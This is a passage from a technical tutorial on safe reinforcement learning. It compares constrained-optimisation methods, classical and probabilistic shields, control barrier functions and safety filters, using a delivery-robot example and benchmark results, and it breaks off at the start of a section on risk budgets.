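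The convergence theorem for finite MDPs holds for any starting policy. The cost approaches its minimum for any β above 0, but the reward is guaranteed to approach the best available at that cost only if β is also below 1. The proof for the reward uses a mixture of the current policy and a better one. Because the update requires only a fraction of the possible improvement, such a mixture eventually satisfies its conditions, so training can't get stuck at a lower reward. The theorem assumes exact values for reward and cost and doesn't give a rate of convergence.

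With a neural network, the program calculates one step that increases reward as much as possible and another that reduces cost as much as possible, then mixes them. It gives the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required fraction β of the predicted cost reduction. A second theorem shows that a small enough mixed step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. Such a step also doesn't lower the reward if β < 1 and the cost step doesn't point against the reward gradient.

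Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using β = 0.75 for SB-TRPO and a cost limit of zero for the others. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, and the results are averages over five training runs. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, then the average reward, counting runs with a violation as 0. Rewards can be negative because agents lose reward when they move away from the goal. TRPO-Lagrangian combines a trust region with an ordinary multiplier.

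| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 81%; 11 | 91%; 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%; 0.33 | 77%; −1.2 | 78%; −0.49 | 79%; −2.7 |
| Car Push | 71%; 0.38 | 93%; −1.3 | 89%; −0.19 | 72%; −0.71 |
| Point Goal | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 79%; 0.09 | 81%; −1.8 |
| Car Goal | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 75%; 0.23 | 69%; −0.59 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%; 860 | 100%; 880 | 60%; 72 | 84%; 860 |
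| Swimmer Velocity | 98%; 48 | 99%; −3.8 | 33%; 1.3 | 95%; −0.33 |

Of these four methods, only SB-TRPO had a positive reward on every task. On the Goal and Push tasks, CPO's agents mostly stayed safe by keeping away from the goal. The update directions support Wagner and colleagues' explanation. On Car Circle, CPO's updates were usually 90° or more from the direction of increasing reward, while SB-TRPO's were mostly 60° to 70° from it.

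But about a third of SB-TRPO's runs on the Goal tasks included a violation, and the average cost on those tasks was 18, not far below the commonly used limit of 25. Both figures are too far from zero for a robot working near people. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. The comparison may also favor SB-TRPO somewhat, because they chose β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9 on these benchmark tasks, while the other methods ran with a software library's default settings.

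Wagner and colleagues also tested some of the competing methods with a looser cost limit of 15. They conclude that on the easier tasks this made agents much less safe without substantially improving rewards. That is true of Swimmer Velocity, where CPO's share of safe runs fell from 99% to 0.1%. But on Car Circle, CPO's safe share fell to 54% while its reward, still counting unsafe runs as 0, rose from 0.96 to 8.3. A looser limit can evidently help an agent that was too cautious to learn the task.

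### Requiring success as well as safety

A cost limit doesn't require the agent to reach its goal. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* requires the probability of reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe states to be at least p, and minimises a running cost, such as battery use, under that constraint. Its training method, RAPCPO, needs an estimate of this reach-avoid probability from each state. One way to get the estimate is to learn a value that is 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states and, elsewhere, γ times the average value of the next state. This value never exceeds the true probability, so a value of at least p shows that the requirement holds.

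The discount γ makes the certificate too low on long tasks. A success after T steps counts as only γᵀ, so with γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a true probability of 0.9 is reported as 0.33. RAPCPO corrects this by dividing the certificate by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The result is more accurate but is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Early in training, the agent rarely reaches the goal, so it has little to learn from. RAPCPO therefore learns a modified value that also gives the agent a signal outside the goal, for example based on its distance from the goal. On Safety Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move while its actions are randomly disturbed, this raised the share of successful runs from 32% to 94%.

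In states where the estimated probability of reaching the goal safely is below p, each update then tries only to raise that probability. In other states, it also tries to reduce the running cost, and if the two aims conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of each gradient. The proof shows that training converges to points where small changes no longer improve a simplified objective, but does not guarantee the best policy or a reach-avoid probability of p.

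In the main experiments p was only 0.5, though the trained agents usually exceeded it by a wide margin. On a simulated aircraft task, 89% of runs succeeded, compared with 74% for an earlier reach-avoid method given the same amount of training. On Safety Hopper, raising p to 0.8 or more increased the running cost sharply but success only slightly. Methods designed for cost limits did worse, but their limit on the running cost was the average minimum that RAPCPO had achieved, which is demanding.

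Requiring a reach-avoid probability of at least p only weakly limits harm, because it allows a violation probability of up to 1 − p. With p = 0.8, the delivery robot could always take the short route, succeeding in 88% of runs and falling in the other 12%. If falls matter more than failed deliveries, the designer needs a separate risk limit.

### What the theory guarantees

The Lagrangian method is exact only if the lowest value of g equals the best reward within the limit. Any difference between the two is called the duality gap. Xu and colleagues credit Paternain and colleagues (2019) with proving that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap under certain assumptions. There is no gap because an agent can choose between policies at random and so achieve any weighted average of their rewards and costs. If the delivery robot may not randomise, the best delivery probability within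 the limit drops to 0.83 while the lowest g stays at 0.845, a gap of 0.015.

Many proofs also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. No policy can do this when the limit is zero.

Xu and colleagues prove that, in a problem with a finite table of states, both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost of CRPO's output after T updates are at most proportional to 1/√T. Halving this error bound therefore takes four times as many updates. Each update also needs an estimate of the policy's values, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to T, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much experience in total.

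For neural networks, Xu and colleagues compare their 1/√T bound on excess cost with an earlier bound for a Lagrangian method, which shrinks more slowly, as 1/T^(1/4). Both are upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods. The neural network result also has an error term that training cannot remove. This term is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide.

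Some bounds on violations during learning let safe policies offset unsafe ones. In the example where the robot switches between two policies, the fall probability averages 0.05 over 1,000 updates, so the net violation is zero. But about 300 of the policies exceed the limit by 0.07 each, a total of 21. Stooke and colleagues count only the excesses when they compare training methods, which is the right measure if the falls are real.

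Even with a perfect algorithm, a robot that learns the risks by trial will fall during training. To estimate a fall probability of 0.05 to within 0.01 with about 95% confidence, it needs roughly 1,900 runs and will fall in about 95 of them. When falls during training are unacceptable, the robot has to learn the risks from another source, such as a simulator, recorded data or a safety model.

### Choosing a method and spotting failure

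A PID Lagrangian method is a sensible first choice for training in simulation with a positive limit on average cost, since it is simple and can be added to almost any learning algorithm. It can limit the violation probability if the designer gives the first violation in a run an undiscounted cost of 1. CRPO is worth trying when there are several limits and tuning a multiplier for each would be laborious. CPO is a better fit when violations during training matter but are tolerable, preferably starting from a policy that is already safe.

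Sauté RL is the best fit for a strict cap on the total cost of each run. When the target is zero cost and some violations in simulation are acceptable, SB-TRPO has the best evidence that it both learns the task and avoids hazards. None of these methods is enough on its own for an agent that could seriously hurt someone.

Most failures show up in plots of the cost, the reward and the multiplier over the course of training.

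| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings above and below the limit | The multiplier reacts too late | Add a proportional term |
| The multiplier keeps rising and reward collapses | The limit may be unattainable | Estimate the minimum violation probability |
| Cost stays far below the limit and reward is low | The multiplier started too high or falls too slowly | Start lower, or use CRPO |
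| The agent stands still or avoids the goal | Updates only reduce cost | Use SB-TRPO, or loosen the limit early in training |
| Average cost is fine but some runs are terrible | The limit applies only to the average | Limit CVaR or cap each run |
| Cost is within the limit in training but not in tests | Discounting, or errors in the learned cost estimates | Measure undiscounted cost on new runs |

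If the cost is still oscillating when training ends, the last policy is an arbitrary choice. The engineer should save several policies during training, select one using new runs, and then test it on a separate set of runs. The final test is needed because some policies do well in the selection runs by luck, so the selected policy tends to look safer in those runs than it is.

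## Blocking every action that could lead to an unsafe state

An agent that trains under a cost limit usually exceeds the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. A shield can prevent this by checking each action before the agent carries it out. Classical shields allow an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever happens in its environment.

### How to build a shield

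Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a safety rule and a safety abstraction, which is a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety. A computer then builds the shield before training starts:

1. It translates the safety rule into an automaton, like the one for the hospital ward.
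2. It combines the automaton with the abstraction, so that each state of the new model records both the robot's situation and its standing under the rule.
3. It removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state in which each action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, it allows exactly those actions whose possible next states all remain.

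W is the set of states that remain after step 3. The shield allows action a in state s when every state s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 is in W. Game theorists call W the winning region because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible result.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn how the water level affects energy use, but the abstraction can omit energy. The combined model has 602 states.

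The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve could let 3 litres drain before it is allowed to open again. These margins follow from removing the states in which an overflow or a dry tank is unavoidable, so nobody had to work them out by hand.

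### Why the probabilities make no difference

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) starts from an MDP and deletes its probabilities, leaving only the list of possible results for each action. The map below shows the effect on Frozen Lake. Each number is the round in which the computer removes that square, and dots mark squares that remain.

```
.  .  .  .
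5  H  1  H
4  3  2  H
H  4  5  G
```

The square between two holes is ruled out as unsafe first. The square below it is ruled out next, because even the safest action there can move the player up into the square between the holes. After five rounds, only the top row and the goal remain, and the only action the shield allows in the top row is steering up.

The computer even removes the square to the left of the goal, where a careful player has only a 1 in 28 chance of falling in. It would remove the same squares in the same order if players slid sideways once in a million moves.

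The delivery robot does better because it has a safe alternative. It could fall on the short route in either kind of weather, so the shield blocks that route and the robot always takes the long one. Removing the risk of a fall lowers the probability of delivery to 0.70, from 0.845 under the best policy within the risk limit.

Classical shields therefore suit dangers that engineers can bound, such as a car's longest braking distance. They work much less well for a drone flying among erratic aircraft, and Koenighofer and colleagues suggest accepting a small risk in such cases.

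### Two ways to attach a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. With a list, the program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. If a policy chooses left, right and up with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids left, the new probabilities are 0.6 for right and 0.4 for up. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, but adapting others can be difficult.

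Correcting an action after the agent chooses it works with any agent, including one that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the action is a quantity such as a speed, the shield can substitute a prepared emergency action, a random safe action, or the safe action closest to the one the agent chose (called projection).

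When the shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the learning algorithm records. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes four options. Suppose the delivery robot proposes the short route, the shield sends it the long way, and the robot earns a reward of 1.

| Recorded action | Recorded reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | The robot may go on proposing the short route, so it needs the shield permanently |
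| Long | 1 | The record describes what happened, but the policy did not choose this action |
| Short | 1 minus a penalty | The robot learns to propose the short route less often |
| Long, and also short | 1, and 1 minus a penalty | The robot learns from both records |

The second option suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that their current policy would not choose. On-policy algorithms learn only from their own choices, so the first or third option suits them better. Koenighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the agent carried out. However, recording the proposed action is also consistent if the shield never changes, because proposing the short route does send the robot the long way.

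The evidence on penalties is mixed. In a grid world test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot that had to avoid a moving opponent found the best path only with three ranked actions and no penalty. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. In their tests, all the shielding methods were safe, and replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than projecting them or restricting the choice in advance.

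Penalties are useful with projection because projection can turn different unsafe actions into the same safe action. Suppose the highest safe speed is 2 m/s and the best speed is 1 m/s. Proposals of 3 and 9 m/s both become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 3 m/s is closer to the best speed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and show that it can stall learning. A penalty proportional to the squared correction fixes the problem, because it is 49 times as large for 9 m/s as for 3 m/s.

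The penalty also changes what the agent is optimising. An agent that always proposes the best safe action incurs no penalty, but one that explores at random near the limit is penalised whenever it proposes an action beyond the limit. It may therefore learn to stay further away than safety requires. A sensible approach is to start without a penalty and add a small one if learning stalls. MASA-Safe-RL, a free software library from Goodall and colleagues, supports experiments with these choices.

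### Safety filters for continuous motion

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't remove states one by one. Control engineers instead look for the largest safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can remain safe forever. It plays the same role as the winning region. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², a state with speed v is in this set if the distance to the wall ahead is at least v²/10. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable if the wall is any closer.

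Reachability analysis calculates the set by working backwards from the unsafe states, much like value iteration but for the worst case. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for exact numerical methods at about six continuous quantities. Beyond that, a neural network can approximate the set, but without the proof of safety.

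A control barrier function avoids calculating the largest safe set. It is a function h(q) of the robot's position q that is positive in safe places, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot whose velocity v the filter can set directly, v must satisfy

∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but its maximum speed of approach falls as it gets closer. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 1 metre away may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the proposed velocity is 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, the smallest correction reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

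*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind. At every control step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem that combines the safety condition with its other aims. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, point out that filters based only on a safe set usually act right at its boundary. With a barrier function, engineers can choose α to make the filter act earlier and more gently.

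The inequality assumes continuous control, but a computer updates the velocity in steps. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, h can then fall below zero only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough in practice. A small safety margin around each obstacle can compensate for this error. Finding a suitable h is often harder than correcting for the steps, especially when obstacles move.

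At each step, a predictive filter instead searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. The plan must keep the robot in safe states and end somewhere it can remain safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill. If the filter finds such a plan, the robot takes the first action. If not, the robot continues with the plan from the previous step, which still ends safely. Some filters save time by testing a prepared backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a new plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the situations in which they leave the agent's action unchanged.

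### Does filtering cost performance?

A perfect filter allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in the largest safe set and replaces every other action with one that is. Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an agent with such a filter can perform as well as the best policy that never fails. Many engineers expect a filter to make an agent worse at its task because it restricts what the agent can try.

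The proof compares two Bellman equations. Let φ(s, a) be the action that comes out of the filter when the agent proposes a in state s, and let r be the reward. The best value with the filter satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) V(s′)]

The filter can output any safe action but no unsafe ones, so choosing the best proposal means choosing the best safe action. The equation therefore has the same solution as one that allows only safe actions. The theorem also guarantees safety throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs still converges under its usual conditions.

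The theorem requires every run to start in the largest safe set, which must not be empty. Rewards must be bounded, and the environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. The theorem does not cover how long training takes, so it does not rule out the stalled learning that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

The theorem compares performance only with that of policies that never fail. By this standard the delivery robot loses nothing, because no policy without falls delivers with probability above 0.70. But it makes 18 fewer deliveries per hundred runs than it would by always taking the short route. Engineers who object that safety reduces performance may be making this second comparison, and their objection is consistent with the theorem.

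Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target past four pillars. In the Circle task, it drives quickly around a circle inside square walls. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned emergency policy, and accepts the action if the car can come almost to a stop without a violation. The other uses a neural network to classify the situation as safe or unsafe. For comparison, Oh and colleagues also trained agents with CPO and with an ordinary learning algorithm that ended each run at the first violation.

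With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in any of five training runs on either task. Its final reward matched the ordinary algorithm's on Goal. On Circle, it learned faster and reached a clearly higher final reward, probably because the unfiltered car wasted many runs hitting the walls. CPO learned much more slowly but eventually reached a similar reward on Goal.

The neural-network filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Its final reward was nearly the same as the simulating filter's on Goal but lower on Circle. Oh and colleagues chose this filter's safety threshold by trying several values on these tasks, so the filter might do worse on a new task.

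These results are good evidence that a filter doesn't have to impair learning. They aren't a direct test of the theorem, because nobody showed that the simulating filter allows every safe action. A filter that blocks some safe actions can make a task impossible. For example, if a robot 0.5 metres wide must stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall, it can't pass through a doorway 1 metre wide, however long it trains.

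In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In their experiment with the video game Seaquest, shielding made no difference to the agent's performance.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter that runs on the robot needs computing power and accurate sensors, and walking robots are often short of both. Yang and colleagues therefore use a filter based on a barrier function only during training, then run the agent without it. During training, the filter corrects each unsafe velocity the agent proposes. The agent also receives a penalty when its proposed velocity violates the barrier function's inequality or differs from the corrected velocity.

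Variants of the method were tested in 1,000 random simulated environments, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or wall.

| Used in training | Success with filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with the filter as its only safety measure did worse than an agent with no safety training when the filter was removed. The filtered agent had never experienced a collision, and nothing had discouraged it from steering towards obstacles and letting the filter correct it. The same could happen to any shielded agent if a software fault switches off its shield, so engineers should test that case before relying on such an agent.

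Once the filter is removed, most of the remaining safety comes from the penalty. Adding the filter to training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the difference was larger, with 91.7% success after training with the filter and 87.6% after training without it. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not.

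They then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when the operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled.

Dropping the filter gives up the guarantee, and in the simulated test it raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for the real robot, so its successes show that the method can work but not how often. The barrier functions also cover only the robot's distance from an obstacle or the position of its foot, so even a working filter would not guarantee that the robot stays upright. The method is useful when a run-time filter is impractical, but the results support keeping the filter where it can run reliably.

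### How shields and filters fail

Sometimes the safe set is empty. If even the best action from the starting state could lead to failure, no classical shield exists. Random disturbances with no upper bound often cause this, because a strong enough gust can push a drone into a wall from anywhere. Engineers can assume a maximum disturbance, but the guarantee then holds only up to that maximum. They can also narrow the definition of failure. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers of self-driving cars often exclude collisions that other road users make unavoidable.

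A barrier function can also require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. With α at 1 per second, a robot 3 metres from a wall may approach at 3 m/s, but it must slow down at 3 m/s². If its brakes manage only 1 m/s², it needs 4.5 metres to stop and will hit the wall. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance for linear systems. In this example, the designer could include speed in the barrier function so that the robot starts braking sooner.

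A missing transition is more dangerous, because the shield appears to work normally. Suppose the long route crosses a bridge that can ice over, and the safety abstraction doesn't include a fall there. The shield then sends the delivery robot over the bridge on every run. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the guarantee ends as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A monitor can compare each observed transition with the abstraction and stop the robot when one doesn't match, but the first mismatch may be the accident itself. The abstraction should therefore include any outcome that engineers can't rule out, even if this makes the shield stricter.

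An agent can also stay safe without ever reaching its goal. A correct shield always leaves at least one action available, but, as on Frozen Lake, that action may not move the agent closer to the goal. Barrier functions can cause the same problem even when the goal is reachable. If a robot touches an obstacle directly between it and the goal, the filter cancels its forward motion, and the robot has no sideways motion to carry it around the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and cases where the robot circles forever.

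In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add conditions that make the system converge towards its target as well as stay safe, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance system. A route planner that takes the obstacles into account can also prevent many deadlocks. In either case, engineers should measure how often the agent reaches its goal with the filter on.

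## Blocking actions when some risk is accepted

A classical shield keeps the delivery robot off the short route in all weather. The robot then delivers with probability 0.70, although 0.845 is possible within the risk limit of 0.05. To do better, a shield has to allow some dangerous actions and block others. This is difficult because the limit applies to whole runs, while a shield checks one action at a time.

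### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action by how much riskier it is than the safest one available. Let Q_min(s, a) be the violation probability if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The lowest of these values is the minimum violation probability, V_min(s). The shield allows action a if

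k · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where k is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With k = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with k = 0 it blocks nothing. A fixed threshold could leave the agent with no action at all in a state where everything is dangerous, but this relative test always allows the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while chased by ghosts. They estimated how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. Their safety model left out the dots, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in a classic maze, and they calculated risks only ten steps ahead. The table gives the share of games won during 300 games of training.

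| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to build shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

A game ends only when the player collects every dot or is caught by a ghost, so every game the player did not win ended in capture. Even with the shield, this happened in 16% of games in the easiest maze and in practically every game in the hardest. According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The shield still raised the average score in the hardest maze from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a fork-lift truck at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

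### Why such tests do not limit the risk of a run

Q_min is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. The shield relies on this assumption at every step, even if the agent has taken a risk at every step so far. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can therefore make a violation highly likely.

This happens in the small example by Heck and colleagues, where a risky action is acceptable only after a cautious start. The agent can pass or gamble at each of two steps, and a gamble leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. A final step has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The minimum violation probability is 0.1 throughout, and one gamble raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With k = 0.5, the shield allows both gambles because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that takes both has a violation probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,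 which exceeds a limit of 0.2.

The relative test also becomes stricter as the risk of the safest action falls. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the shield with k = 0.5 allows a risk of up to 0.8. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any k above 0. The delivery robot can always take the long route without falling, so this shield blocks the short route in all weather, exactly as a classical shield does. Setting k to 0 would allow the short route in all weather, so no value of k allows it in some weather and blocks it in other weather.

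An additive test avoids this problem by allowing any action whose risk is at most a fixed amount higher than that of the safest action. If that amount is 0.05, the delivery robot may take the short route in dry weather. But the agent can add that much risk at every step, so the test still doesn't limit the total risk.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which assumes that the agent will act as dangerously as possible after the action. This limits the total risk, but it may block every action. Before the delivery robot has looked outside, its probability of falling is 0.12 if it acts as dangerously as possible, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would not let it start.

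### Why no shield can do everything

A classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield has both properties, even if it can observe everything that has happened in the current run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions.

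The delivery robot is enough to prove this for a limit of 0.05. Consider two policies:

- Policy A takes the long route when it is dry and the short route with probability 0.5 when it is wet. Its fall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05.
- Policy B takes the short route when it is dry, and with probability 0.3 when it is wet. Its fall probability is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

Both are within the limit, so a shield that never interferes with safe policies must leave both unchanged. Now suppose a robot behaves like B on dry runs and like A on wet runs. On each run, the shield observes exactly what it would observe under the policy the robot is following, so it must allow the short route on dry runs and allow it with probability 0.5 on wet runs. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the robot falls with probability 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

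Whether a choice on a wet run is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done on a dry day. Nothing that happens on a wet run reveals that, so more computing power or a better model would not help. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy is then safe only if it is safe on every possible run.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Since a shield can't observe what the agent would have done on other runs, it has to make an assumption. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other runs, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible. Each keeps a running total:

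```
risk taken    = Σ p_k × (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))
risk avoided  = Σ p_k × (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k))
```

Here d_k is the set of action probabilities the agent chose at step k, and p_k is the probability that a run would have reached that step in the same way. V_max and Q_max are the counterparts of V_min and Q_min for an agent that acts as dangerously as possible. The optimistic shield allows a choice if the risk taken is at most the limit minus V_min at the start. The pessimistic shield allows a choice if the risk avoided is at least V_max at the start minus the limit. When a shield rejects a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

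For the delivery robot, the optimistic shield sets the limit on risk taken at 0.05. Taking the short route when it is dry adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the shield allows it. Taking the short route with probability y when it is wet adds 0.5 × 0.20 × y, so the shield allows any y up to 0.5. A robot that always takes the short route when it is dry and takes it half the time when it is wet falls with probability 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, as in the proof.

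The excess can be far larger. Suppose there are 20 equally likely kinds of weather, and in each the robot can choose a route on which it is certain to fall. Each such choice adds only 1/20 = 0.05 to the risk taken, so the optimistic shield would allow all of them, and the robot would fall on every run.

The pessimistic shield requires 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 of risk avoided. On a dry run, even the long route avoids only 0.02, so the shield never allows the short one. On a wet run, taking the short route with probability y avoids 0.10 × (1 − y), so the shield allows any y up to 0.3. The robot can therefore take the short route when the slope is wet and dangerous, but not when it is dry and much safer, so it stays within the limit but loses most of the benefit.

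| Shield | Short route allowed when dry | Short route allowed when wet | Highest fall probability | Best delivery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Never | Never | 0 | 0.70 |
| Pessimistic | Never | Up to 30% | 0.03 | 0.715 |
| Saturated, favouring wet runs | Never | Up to 50% | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| Saturated, favouring dry runs | Always | Up to 30% | 0.05 | 0.845 |
| Optimistic | Always | Up to 50% | 0.07 | 0.855 |

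A saturated shield is a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove that one always exists, and usually there are many. For the delivery robot, any shield that allows the short route in up to a share x of dry runs and up to a share 0.5 − 0.2x of wet runs is saturated. The table shows the two extremes, x = 0 and x = 1. Only the second allows the best policy within the limit, so knowing that a shield is saturated isn't enough to tell whether it is useful.

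### Building a saturated shield from experience

Heck and colleagues build such a shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, a program calculates the highest violation probability that any allowed policy could have if the shield also allowed that choice. If the result is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield. The finished shield therefore depends on the order of the log. If the log begins with a wet run on which the delivery robot took the short route with probability 0.5, that choice uses up the whole limit, and the finished shield blocks the short route on dry runs.

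The shield can also grow while the agent is working. It blocks a new risky choice at first, then allows it from the next run onwards if the choice fits within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. The shield would then allow the dry slope on a dry day and the wet slope on a wet day, which would bring the probability of a fall back to 0.07.

They tested the shields on four simulated problems: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone delivery tasks. They ran each problem with three agents (a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and one that acted at random) and three risk limits, for 36 combinations in total. The table gives the violation probability and the share of allowed actions for the greedy agent at a risk limit of 0.2.

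| Problem | No shield | Classical | Additive test | Optimistic | Built during use | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 100% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Battery | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.165; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.586; 97% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

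The constructed shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more actions than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield and the relative test did no better than the classical shield on any problem. The additive test broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It sometimes did well, as on the large drone task, but there was no guarantee beforehand that it would.

The figures for the optimistic shield and the shield built during use come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while the others are exact calculations. This difference probably explains why the battery problem appears much safer under the optimistic shield than with no shield, even though the optimistic shield blocked nothing.

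A log is useful only if situations recur. On the small drone task, the agent that acted at random rarely repeated a history, and after a million steps the shield built from its log still allowed no more actions than the classical shield. A version that uses only the present state allowed 81% of this agent's actions at a limit of 0.2, compared with 72%. But with other agents, ignoring the past often made the shield much stricter.

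Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. With the greedy agent, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 actions per second, including simulation time. The shield built from a log handled 1,600 to 2,300, and the one built during use 700 to 1,800. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. Heck and colleagues measured how many actions each shield allowed, but not how well the agents did their tasks. This gap is more important because a shield can allow the wrong risks, as in the delivery robot example.

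### Letting the agent divide its risk budget

A shield can instead track a risk budget, the violation probability still allowed for the rest of the run. Goodall and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which give the delivery robot very different results.

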